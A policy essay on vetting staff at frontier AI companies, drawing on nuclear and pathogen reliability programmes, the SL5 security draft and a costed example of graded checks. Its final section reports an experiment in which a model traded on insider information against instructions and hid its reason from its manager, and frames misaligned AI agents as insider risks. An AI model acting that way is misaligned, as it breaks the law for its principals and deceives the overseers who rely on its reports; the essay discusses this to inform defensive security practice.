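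The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could include staff vetting in its internal controls, and an auditor could ask about it, but that would still be very different from a security clearance.

### Who should run the checks?

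The state could vet AI engineers, the companies could do it, or the companies could do it with the state's advice.

| | The state | The company | The company with state advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A classified contract or a new law | Ordinary employment, within privacy and discrimination law | NSPM-11, if the company is willing |
| Intelligence files | Available | Not available | Possibly available through an agency |
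| Waiting time | Often months | Usually days or weeks | Unknown |
| Who makes the decision | An official | The employer | The employer |
| Use at the next employer | Often possible | Rarely | Only if the companies agree to it |

Only the state can check a name against what its intelligence agencies and foreign partners have learned. This matters most for applicants with false identities, whom Anthropic says it has already encountered. Lying on a federal questionnaire is also a crime, whereas someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job. Clearances can also transfer quickly. The council reports that one part of the defence department takes about two days to accept someone whom another part has already vetted. AI companies that hire one another's staff might value that speed.

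But clearances tied to contracts would leave the companies dependent on the government's goodwill. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with limited exceptions. If an AI company lost its classified work in such a dispute, its engineers could lose their clearances too, even though they would be just as trustworthy as before and the model weights just as attractive to thieves. An engineer refused a clearance would also find it hard to get a court to reconsider the decision.

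The state can vet private workers without giving them clearances. The US government already screens airport workers, who never see classified information, before they may enter secure areas. Congress could require something similar for engineers with access to model weights, and it would not have to exclude non-citizens. But Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* reports that auditors found airport workers who had received badges before their background checks were complete. The auditors also found that the screening sometimes used inaccurate identity information and that the FBI was not monitoring some workers' criminal records as it should have been.

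A company that does its own vetting can start immediately and include every employee, citizen or not. It also knows who has access to what, which a government official would have to learn from the company. But its investigators can't see intelligence files, and they may feel pressure to approve a top researcher whom a rival also wants to hire.

Government advice could fill part of that gap. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, already advises businesses on screening staff and judging which roles carry the most risk, while the employer makes the decisions. In the United States, an AI company could ask the few dozen people who can move its model weights to consent to a check by an intelligence agency. Because there would be so few checks, DCSA's backlog would matter little if the government gave them priority.

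An agency might warn a company about an engineer but refuse to say why, because the explanation would expose a source. The company would then have to choose between ignoring the warning and taking away the engineer's access on evidence that neither of them had seen. It could reduce the harm to her by moving her, at the same pay, to work that doesn't involve the model weights. The absence of a warning would also be weak evidence that an engineer is trustworthy, since some of the most damaging American spies held clearances for years.

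Despite these difficulties, a company check with state advice looks like the best of the three options for most AI staff. The company would run basic checks on everyone, much as British employers do with the BPSS, and the government would provide intelligence only on the small group with the most dangerous access. This approach needs no new secrecy law and keeps foreign researchers eligible. Its success depends on agencies answering quickly, and they have not yet shown publicly that they will answer at all.

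It would do little about chief executives, because they could overrule the people who received the advice. A facility clearance is stricter, because the company's most senior manager must normally hold a clearance at the same level as the company. A refusal would therefore put the company's classified work at risk. But the president can make exceptions to these procedures. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report by MS Now that one of Trump's closest aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, and submitted the forms only after colleagues raised concerns and Trump intervened. She has since received her clearance.

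## Reliability programmes in nuclear and pathogen work

Clearance officials try to predict whether someone will keep secrets for years. Managers of nuclear sites and high-security pathogen laboratories are more immediately concerned with whether the person on today's shift is drunk, ill or furious with a colleague. Their reliability programmes are the closest precedent for vetting AI engineers because they cover civilian scientists and operators and base their requirements on what each person can access.

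### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy oversees the building and upkeep of nuclear weapons, and contractors' staff do much of the work. In 2004 the department merged two older vetting schemes into the Human Reliability Program, which covers both its own employees and contractors' staff.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers people who handle, guard or transport nuclear explosives or the most dangerous quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, and people who know the weak points in the protection of such cargo. Managers can nominate other jobs whose holders could do serious damage, but they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable. An AI company that followed this rule would try to remove an engineer's dangerous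 access before screening her for personal problems such as heavy drinking.

A candidate must have a high-level clearance and must not have used hallucinogens in the past five years. She takes drug and alcohol tests and may have to pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which sometimes includes a polygraph. A doctor examines her, and a psychologist gives her a standard test and an interview. Both must have a written analysis of the job before they start, so that they assess her fitness for that job rather than her general health.

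Her certificate lasts twelve months at most. To renew it, she sees the doctor and the psychologist again, though she repeats the psychological test only every third year. Her supervisor reviews her conduct, a security specialist rereads her file, and a manager weighs the results. She also takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and has two hours to report for each. If her breath-alcohol reading is 0.02%, a quarter of the usual American limit for drivers, she must go home for 24 hours.

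Between reviews, she must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. After five days off sick, she has to see the medical staff before resuming normal duties. Supervisors watch for signs such as deceit, recurring money trouble, unusual stress and ignored safety procedures.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately remove that person from these duties, bar them from areas that hold nuclear material, even with an escort, and tell management within 24 hours. Under the rules, this is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and it is not in itself a reason to cut their pay. Officials can then reinstate the person, wait for treatment to finish, or revoke the certificate with written reasons and a chance of review. Someone who completes drug or alcohol rehabilitation can return,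 subject to three years of unannounced tests.

Temporary removal makes it easier to act on a weak suspicion. A supervisor may hesitate to end a man's career over a week of apparent agitation, but would more readily move him to other work while a doctor talks to him. This lowers *C* in the inequality set out earlier, because a harmless person who is wrongly removed loses some time and suffers some embarrassment but keeps his job.

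### Missile crews and submarine guards

The US armed forces have had a Personnel Reliability Program since the early 1960s. It covers people who work, or are training to work, with nuclear weapons, the systems that control them and special nuclear material, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The Department of Defense keeps these jobs for its own military and civilian staff unless a senior official decides contractors are necessary.

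GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) describes the programme's two levels. People in "critical" positions have access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them, while those in "controlled" positions have access without the knowledge. AI companies could use the same distinction, since a guard who can enter a server room is less dangerous than an engineer who would know what to copy there.

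A unit's commander usually decides who qualifies for nuclear work. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* lists nine requirements, among them US citizenship, a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview with the commander and continuous monitoring by colleagues. Candidates must also have a positive attitude to nuclear weapons. An AI company that copied this requirement might drive out the researchers most likely to object to an unsafe test.

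The best removal figures are old. They are the Defense Department's annual totals, which Abrams (1991) collected in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*.

| Year | People in the programme | Removed that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

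Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals over the whole period, and character or mental traits for another 20%. Courts-martial and convictions, poor attitude, alcohol and negligence made up the rest, and there was no category for spying. Abrams attributes most of the fall in the rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the forces introduced in 1981.

He concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with American nuclear weapons at any one time. That is a loose use of the figures, because a sailor who smoked marijuana or disliked his job was not necessarily unstable, and the programme had caught the people he was counting. The people it missed are more worrying. Between January 1989 and January 1990, a certified marine at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State shot himself in a guard tower, and three other men with links to the base, who had also been certified,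 killed seven people between them. Two of the killers were technicians who helped to control the firing of submarine missiles. Recent reviews had found no grounds for removing any of the men's certification.

Their colleagues knew things about them that never reached the officials in charge of the programme. The marine had talked about suicide and reincarnation, but other servicemen told investigators that he was always joking around. One of the technicians drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said that he would have no problem killing someone. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of a problem from colleagues, and the rules at the time did not require colleagues to report one.

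By 2014 the programme had the opposite problem. Two reviews of the nuclear forces, summarised by GAO, found that it had come to centre on preparing for inspections. Inspectors read hundreds of medical and personnel files and objected to the wrong colour of ink. To protect themselves, some units suspended people whenever they had a medical appointment off the base. Some staff then went without treatment they needed, while others learned to claim stress to escape hard duties.

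In 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards it had earlier removed or rejected and found 2,628 of them, or 83%, eligible. Some had recovered from medical problems and the rules had changed, so the earlier decisions were not necessarily all wrong. But a programme that rarely revisits its refusals will lose many people it could use. Inspectors have since moved from auditing files to interviews and discussions of hypothetical cases. Officers at one nuclear base said their staff felt more comfortable admitting mistakes, although the Air Force had not yet measured whether its wider changes worked.

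### Nuclear power plants

Commercial nuclear plants are a better model for AI companies because the plant's operator decides who gets in. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the minimum checks, which it first published in 1991. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization*, these include reviews of a person's credit, criminal record, education and past jobs, interviews with references, and initial drug, alcohol and psychological screening.

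Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, everyone who may enter the protected areas without an escort must pass an exam on spotting dangerous behaviour. They must report any such behaviour they see, as well as their own arrests. Supervisors review each person every year, and the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. People in critical jobs have these checks every three years and a new psychological assessment every five.

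The critical jobs at a nuclear plant include administering its computer networks, and the rules cover anyone whose duties let them affect the plant's safety electronically, even from home. Nuclear vetting therefore already extends to people who never go near a reactor. An engineer who can switch off an AI model's safeguards from a laptop has similar access.

Nuclear plant managers must reapprove the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days, and only those who still need access may stay on it. An AI company could do the same for permission to copy model weights, at little cost. Executives would need approval too. A nuclear plant's chief executive needs the same approval as an operator to enter the control room alone, though the official who decides may well be the executive's employee.

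Nuclear plant operators share information about people they have refused access. Anyone refused by one operator can't enter another's protected areas, even with an escort, until the second operator has completed a full set of checks. Frontier AI companies have no comparable arrangement. To limit unfairness, plant operators must tell people why they were refused and offer an impartial internal review. Foreign staff are eligible for access, but the operator must verify their immigration status.

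Drug tests give a rare measure of how accurate colleagues' suspicions are. In 1997, according to the NRC, 0.28% of random tests at nuclear sites came back positive, compared with 21% of tests that managers ordered because of someone's behaviour or other evidence. These suspicions were wrong about four times in five, but they were still far better than chance. Random tests found slightly more people in total, 172 against 149, because there were about 84 times as many of them. Random testing generally runs at 50% of covered staff a year, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*, a law firm's account of the rules and proposed changes. An AI company could not check suspicions of disloyalty as quickly, because no comparable test for disloyalty exists.

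The NRC also allows a different access programme at some newer reactors if the operator can show that an accident would do limited harm outside the plant, even if nobody contained it. The Code of Federal Regulations still requires background investigations and behavioural observation at these reactors. AI companies could likewise grade jobs by how much harm an engineer could do if every other safeguard failed.

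### The FBI's check on pathogen researchers

American scientists who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, which the law calls select agents, face a much simpler check. Congress required it in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. A laboratory tells the government who needs access, and each person sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches its databases for disqualifying facts, and the health or agriculture department then refuses access or grants it for up to three years.

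The law bars people who

- face charges for, or have a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- are fugitives, or use illegal drugs
- are in the country unlawfully, or are citizens of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism and lack permanent residence
- have a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- have been committed to a mental institution or found mentally incompetent by a court or similar authority
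- belong to or act for a terrorist organisation.

Access can also be refused to someone whom the authorities reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

This check is quick and treats everyone alike, because nobody has to judge the scientist's character. By 2009 the FBI had screened tens of thousands of people and refused about 1% or fewer. The rate may be low because laboratories don't nominate people who would obviously fail. The list may also describe few of the people who would misuse a pathogen, since it would not have covered the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

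### What the Army missed about Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. After years of pursuing another scientist, the FBI settled on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped investigators analyse the powder. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI closed the case in 2010, having concluded that he acted alone.

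No court tested that conclusion. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where they came from. The FBI also relied on his behaviour, including unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, led by Gregory Saathoff of the University of Virginia, later studied Ivins's sealed medical records with court permission. In its 2011 report, the panel said that he should never have had a security clearance or access to anthrax. He had a long obsession with a women's student society and had broken into its houses. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel said that the Army could have learned of his disqualifying behaviour from his treatment records, which he had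 agreed to release, but that nobody followed them up.

The panel knew that the FBI had blamed Ivins for five deaths, and a disturbing file looks more like a warning when its subject is the main suspect. Many troubled people never hurt anyone. But the plan to poison someone was a serious warning whether or not Ivins sent the letters, and it should have been enough to suspend his access while a doctor assessed him. As at Bangor, someone knew about the danger, but the people who controlled access did not. A longer questionnaire would have solved that problem only if Ivins had answered honestly.

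He kept working with dangerous pathogens for about six years after the letters, so the new FBI check evidently did not stop him. He had no serious conviction, and no court had committed him to an institution.

### Should every laboratory have a reliability programme?

After Ivins's death, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone with access to select agents should join a national reliability programme. In its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the board advised against one. It found little evidence that such programmes could identify people who would later misuse a pathogen. It also expected the cost and intrusion to push good scientists into other fields, including some the country needed for work on vaccines and treatments. The board preferred a stronger FBI check, better local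 management and a culture in which scientists felt responsible for reporting problems. It also wanted the government to concentrate on the most dangerous agents.

Supporters of a reliability programme can point first to Ivins. If the FBI was right about him, one scientist killed five people and caused a national panic, and treatment records that might have helped stop him were available on request. Supporters can also argue that the board set a standard of proof no programme could meet, because deliberate attacks by laboratory staff are too rare to study statistically. Even a programme that cannot predict attacks may help prevent accidents, which are far more common, by keeping a drunk or exhausted scientist away from a dangerous culture for a day.

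The board was right about the evidence, and the military's experience supports its fear of excess. But the board's remedy depended on colleagues speaking up, which the sailors at Bangor hadn't done without a formal duty. The government compromised by requiring laboratories, since 2013, to follow extra rules for a top tier of agents, which then numbered about a dozen and included those that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. Laboratories must assess each person's suitability before and after granting access, and set up ways for staff to report themselves and one another. Each laboratory designs its own process, so a small university may do much less than the Army. Researchers who work only with lower-tier agents don't need the additional assessment.

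### Guarding material and guarding files

Vetting is only one of the US government's protections for a warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) lists it alongside guards, gates, safety features built into the weapon, and the rule that launch crews work in pairs. If a reliability programme passes the wrong person, that person still has to get past the other protections. AI companies can copy some of these more easily than others, because they guard information rather than weapons.

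| | Can a thief leave the original in place? | What might reveal the theft? | Can a second person prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | No | An empty space | Yes |
| Pathogen culture | Yes, by taking a trace and growing it | Possibly nothing | Yes, by watching closely |
| Model weights | Yes, by copying them | Network and access logs | Yes, if the system requires both people's approval |
| Research idea | Yes, by remembering it | Possibly nothing, until a rival uses it | No |

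Model weights are more like a pathogen than a bomb, because someone can steal them without leaving anything visibly missing. A laboratory that counts the vials in its freezer may not notice that someone has taken a speck from one, and a company may still have all its weights after a thief has copied them. Neither theft can be reversed with confidence, because the thief may have made more copies. Unlike a speck of anthrax, though, weights are bulky enough that a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Those of a leading model may take up a terabyte or more.

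The two-person rule may work better for model weights than for pathogens. In a laboratory, the second person can look away or leave, and many civilian laboratories let qualified scientists work alone. Software can block copying of the weights until two authorised people have approved the request. However, an approver can still accept every request without reading it, which is easier to do on a screen than when standing beside a colleague in a laboratory.

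Watching behaviour would be harder at AI companies. Nuclear operators work fixed shifts to written procedures, so a supervisor notices when someone departs from them. AI researchers may keep irregular hours, work partly from home and run new kinds of experiments. Long nights alone at work helped to make Ivins a suspect, but many employees at an AI company would be working late before a product launch. The company would have to rely more on its logs, which record what people do to files but not whether they have begun to talk about revenge.

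None of these programmes can stop research ideas from leaking. A researcher who has learned how to train a model at half the cost can explain the method to a rival without opening a file. Secrecy law binds weapons designers, who also carry secrets in their heads, but it does not cover commercial research or commercial model weights. Companies can limit who learns a valuable technique, though this slows work, or they can sue after a leak.

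A full reliability programme therefore makes sense for the few people who can move model weights or disable safeguards, and much less sense for everyone who has valuable knowledge. If a company had 40 people with that access and removed them at the military's 1990 rate, it would lose about one a year. It would need trained replacements, because a manager with nobody else to run the system has a strong reason to ignore a warning about the person who does.

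## Raising scrutiny with access and model capability

A company that puts forty people through a reliability programme still has to decide how closely to vet the other few thousand. Premise 4 is that the company can divide access so that few people need deep vetting. Premise 2 is that possible harm grows with access and model capability, which would justify stricter checks as either one rises. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the source of the clearance-like checks described earlier, is an attempt to apply both premises.

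### The SL5 levels

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report describes five levels of security for an AI company, each strong enough to stop more capable attackers than the one below. Level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target, and level 5 should stop the most capable states. The report also identifies 38 ways to attack a company, which Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Five of them work through people: bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, putting pressure on the organisation, and abusing approved access. Checks at hiring are aimed mainly at planted candidates.

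Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force behind their draft wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach security level 5 within six months of deciding to. Current best practice falls short of that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

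The draft also sorts jobs inside the company into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much an employee in each job can access. Security levels, by contrast, describe how well a company can defend itself.

| Level | Checks before access | Monitoring | What the employee must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
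| SenL-3 | The same form | Closer than at SenL-2 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Closer again | Also to accept two-person approval and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

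SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the model weights. The draft leaves the jobs in between to a companion document. If access alone determined the level, a recruiter would be at SenL-1 and a product engineer a level or so higher. Someone who tests models for weapons knowledge would probably be at SenL-3 or SenL-4.

Even at the lowest level, the company repeats the screening every 18 months, compared with every 13 months for the custodians. Nuclear plants repeat their criminal and credit checks on people in critical jobs only every three years. A recruiter at an SL5 company would therefore face these checks more often than the people who run a reactor's computer networks.

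The draft's rule on rooms is a bigger problem for premise 4. It requires every computer that can reach protected models to be inside a Red Zone, a shielded and alarmed area with no wireless devices and almost no windows. Anyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But researchers who train and study the models would work in these rooms every day. A company would have to raise most of them to SenL-5 or find each of them an escort, and either way the top level would include far more people than a handful of custodians. The rule makes more sense at the kind of company the draft is mainly written for, where AI systems do nearly all the research and few people need to go in.

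### Can a company vet its own custodians?

The first open question Thiergart and colleagues list is whether private vetting is adequate. If companies need help, the government might provide it through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

If the attacker is a state with a billion dollars and several years, it can create a false background that passes a company's interviews and record searches, so private vetting is probably not enough for the custodians of the weights. It may be enough for most other staff, because a spy in one of those jobs would still have to get past the protections around the weights.

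The draft's other rules guard against a custodian who turns out to be disloyal. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on protected weights must be at SenL-5. Staff can run code on the machines that hold the weights only after someone has tested and signed it. The connection out of those machines is physically too slow to carry a whole model away in a reasonable time. If that limit works, a disloyal custodian can do much less harm, and the company depends less on having judged her character correctly.

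Nevo wants the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, to design a screening process for AI companies. He says this may require exceptions to employment law and points to nuclear regulation as a precedent. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that companies employ security officers who know how to adjudicate clearances, and that the NSA's AI Security Center give companies intelligence about insider threats. Under these proposals, AI companies could still make the final decision, as nuclear plant operators do.

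### Schemes with fewer levels

Khawam and Schnabel propose three grades in their article for Just Security. They wrote it about foreign staff, but they grade people by access.

Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search for their names on government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking ability, would also go through a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, meaning regular travel, continuing relationships, and business or financial ties. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would also face continuous vetting and fill in a detailed questionnaire, which the company would assess using the government's clearance guidelines.

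This makes recruiting much easier than the SL5 draft does, but the middle grade could become very large. If a company lets all its staff try a new model for a week before release, nearly everyone will have queried an unreleased model. A better boundary might be whether the safeguards are switched on, since an employee using a model with them on can do little more than a customer could a week later. The middle grade's review also covers only foreign ties, so it would miss an engineer who plans to sell secrets to an American rival.

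The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a single cut-off for background checks. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to check employees and contractors who can read or change the weights of unreleased models, or who work on the systems that control access to them. The commitment includes people who might reasonably obtain such access, so a company can't avoid the checks by making staff ask permission first. The code doesn't specify how deep the checks should be. Someone who tests a model for bioweapons knowledge through an ordinary interface, without access to the weights, would apparently need no check. The code is voluntary, although companies can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

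Three grades seem about right. A single cut-off treats a weapons tester the same as a salesperson, while five grades mean more boundaries to enforce and more people moving between grades. An extra grade is useful only if it changes how the company treats people, but the SL5 draft applies the same monitoring and agreements to SenL-1 and SenL-2.

### What the companies say they do

AI companies describe their own vetting only in general terms. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. This is the company's own account, and it lacks details about which staff go through which checks. Anthropic has also reportedly hired former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. Its national security advisory council, which includes a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA, doesn't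 vet anyone.

OpenAI controls access partly by physical means. The Financial Times reported that it uses turnstiles and separate access rules, and closes off parts of its offices as "tented spaces". In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. According to one unnamed person cited in a Reuters story carried by NDTV, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August 2026.

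OpenAI has closed areas and Meta has a restricted building, which suggests that these companies grade people by where they can go. This is sensible and doesn't require a questionnaire. But if the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are true, such rules don't always keep unauthorized people out.

Outsiders can't tell from the companies' statements or the press reports whether premise 4 is true. To show whether it is, a company would have to publish how many people hold each kind of access, for example "63 people can copy the weights of our best model, down from 110 last year." Outsiders would learn a good deal from this, and it would be of little use to a thief.

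### Access and capability

Scrutiny can depend on what a person can reach or on how capable the model is. People often merge these two rules, but they can give different answers. A custodian of an old, weak model has deep access to something of little value to a thief, and so would face more scrutiny under the first rule than under the second. The reverse is true of a product engineer who uses the newest, very powerful model only by asking it questions through a filtered, logged interface.

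| | Old or weak model | Newest, most capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Can only ask questions, with filters on | Light check | Light check |
| Can ask questions with filters off | Light check | Middle check |
| Can copy the weights or disable safeguards | Light or middle check | Deep check |

*AI Security Priorities* states the access rule, that a person's clearance should match or exceed the sensitivity of the information they use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, proposes a version of the capability rule for security in general. A company would identify any internal model that poses more risk than its best public one, considering safeguards and tendencies as well as abilities, and protect it more strictly by default. Thiergart and colleagues combine the two rules, using a model's capability to determine whether it is "covered" and a person's access to covered models to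 set that person's sensitivity level.

Premise 2 is more convincing if the two rules are considered separately. A promotion raises *H*, the harm a dangerous person would do, for only one employee, so a company can handle promotions one at a time. A more capable model raises *H* for everyone who can misuse it, which may create hundreds of cases at once.

The capability rule also has a timing problem. A company learns what a model can do by testing it, and by then researchers may have been using early versions for weeks. OpenAI's staff had already built Astra when the company rated it Critical for cybersecurity. If vetting starts only after such a result, the people who trained the model have already had access to it. Under the precautionary approach in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a company could avoid this by treating its next model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

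Under the SL5 draft, each company sets its own capability thresholds, so a company in a hurry has a reason to set them high or delay testing. An outside assessor could help, and wouldn't need access to anyone's personal file to assess a model.

Vetting levels should also be able to fall. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one. That is reasonable because a thief would gain little from the weaker model's weights, although its training methods could still be worth protecting. Without a rule like this, each new model would add people to the stricter levels and nobody would move down.

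### An invented company with 5,000 staff

Suppose a company with 5,000 staff uses three grades of vetting. Seven hundred staff use unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities, another 100 can move weights or disable safeguards, and the remaining 4,200 are in neither group. All the figures here, including the costs, are made up.

| Grade | Staff before the new model | Staff after it | Cost of one check | Checks finished per week |
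|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4,200 | 3,840 | $200 | No queue |
| Middle | 700 | 1,020 | $3,000 | 30 |
| Deep | 100 | 140 | $15,000 | 4 |

Checking everyone at the right grade initially costs $4.44 million. Giving all 5,000 people the deep check would cost $75 million, so grading saves about 94% and spares most staff the intrusion. These figures support Premise 4 so far, provided that the 4,200 people in the light grade can't reach anything dangerous.

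Then a new model crosses the company's threshold for hacking ability, and 400 people need to move up a vetting level. The 360 product engineers who will work on the model without its filters move from light to middle, and the 40 researchers who will handle its weights move from middle to deep.

The new checks cost $1.68 million, which the company can easily afford, but waiting for clearance is more expensive. At 30 checks a week, the last product engineer waits twelve weeks, and at four a week, the last researcher waits ten. If everyone sat idle until cleared, the company would lose about 2,560 weeks of work, or 49 years. At an average salary of $400,000, that is nearly $20 million, more than ten times the cost of the checks.

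While the 40 researchers wait for clearance, the 660 people in the middle grade and 100 in the deep grade whose checks are sufficient can keep working. But the 40 may be the people who understand the new model best. The company could pause the work until they are cleared, much as Anthropic paused training to strengthen its security, though few companies would do that for paperwork.

Provisional access is more practical. The SL5 draft allows it if other controls make up for the unfinished check. The 360 engineers could begin with the filtered version of the model, with the company logging what they ask. Each of the 40 researchers could work beside someone who has already passed the deep check and must approve anything dangerous. With 100 such people available, this would be tiresome but possible for ten weeks. The SL5 escort rule could require those same 100 people to accompany all 700 in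 the middle grade indefinitely, about seven each. But provisional access isn't always lawful. Just Security notes that if a foreign engineer needs an export licence for part of the work, the company must keep her away from that part while the application is pending.

It is best to vet people before the model arrives. Companies plan training runs months ahead and know roughly who will work on them. If this company started vetting twelve weeks early, nobody would have to wait. If the model then fell short of the threshold, the company would have wasted $1.68 million. On these figures, starting early pays for itself if the chance of crossing the threshold is more than about 8%. This calculation leaves out the intrusion on people who turn out not to have needed the check.

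Early vetting also lets a company reject applicants before they learn how the model works. If a researcher fails vetting after six months on the model, the company can revoke her access, but she will still know what she has learned.

### What blurs the levels

In a real company, some of the 4,200 people in the light grade would have access to more than their job titles suggest. OpenAI's single code repository is one example, and according to the Reuters story, the company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, its internal chat. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. An engineer who can read the design of an unreleased model in such places belongs in a higher grade, regardless of the role in her contract.

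A company should therefore base grades on account access rather than job title. It can list everything an account can open and, if something is too sensitive for that grade, move the file or vet the person. It should also test whether these limits work. Nevo proposes that government hackers attack important AI systems using an insider's login details, to see how far a rogue employee could get. A company could run a simpler version by asking a trusted engineer in the light grade to try to reach the weights.

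Transfers between teams cause problems that develop more slowly. The SL5 draft requires new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive job, and a review of every job's level at least once a year. But an engineer who spends a year testing models for weapons knowledge and then moves to less sensitive work on a product team may keep her old permissions because nobody remembers to remove them. The nuclear practice of reapproving access lists every 31 days would catch that. She would still have the knowledge she gained, so she may need to keep following some of the higher grade's rules, such as reporting foreign contacts, for a while after the move.

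Outside evaluators don't fit easily into grades designed for employees. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that companies and governments adopt shared names for levels of access. Black-box access usually means sending questions to a model and reading its answers, white-box access means seeing its inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. RUSI also warns against letting security concerns obstruct evaluations that are critical for safety. Shared names could help prevent this, because an assessor who works for four companies might then need one check instead of four.

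Access to ideas is the hardest to grade. RAND has studied how companies might protect their algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. Unlike weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. File permissions can't stop a salesperson from overhearing one at lunch or seeing it on someone's screen. RAND still thinks companies can reduce the risk substantially with practical steps, many of which are probably normal practice already. Closed-off work areas, like those reported at OpenAI, are one such step. But researchers get ideas from talking to people outside their own team, so a company that restricted conversations as strictly as files would probably lose some of those ideas. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for weights than for ideas.

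### AI agents with staff permissions

An AI agent that works with an engineer's permissions can open anything she can open, including documents she would never have found herself, so she can learn more without any change in her official level. The AI tool that Alfozan allegedly used to look up executives' Saudi meetings was meant for OpenAI staff, and nothing in the allegation suggests that he had to break into anything. A company should review everyone's access on the day it gives its staff such a tool.

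The risk is greater if the agent has its own permissions. Suppose a company builds an assistant that can read every internal document, and a recruiter asks it what the research team is working on. It might summarise a document she is not allowed to open. The usual remedy is to give the agent only the access that both the user and the task require. This makes the assistant less useful, so someone will eventually ask for an exception.

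The agent may also do harm that nobody asked for. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways" and argue that the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) reaches a similar position from the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Nobody has to settle whether a model has intentions before treating it as a possible insider. Apollo Research, which published the 2026 paper on its website, says AI models have recently gained access to classified data and restricted networks, so the risk already extends to government work.

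Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model received an inside tip about a company's shares and traded on it, although it had been told management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. They caution that this need not involve deceit in the human sense. The trade would be just as illegal for the company that owns the account either way.

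A company can't vet an AI agent as it would an engineer, because a model has no debts, former employers or relatives abroad to check. Martin and Mercer note that it also won't act on a grievance against its manager, and they would judge it instead by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and robustness. In one respect this is easier than vetting a person, because a company can put the same model through thousands of tempting situations and record what it does, which no employer could do with a job applicant.

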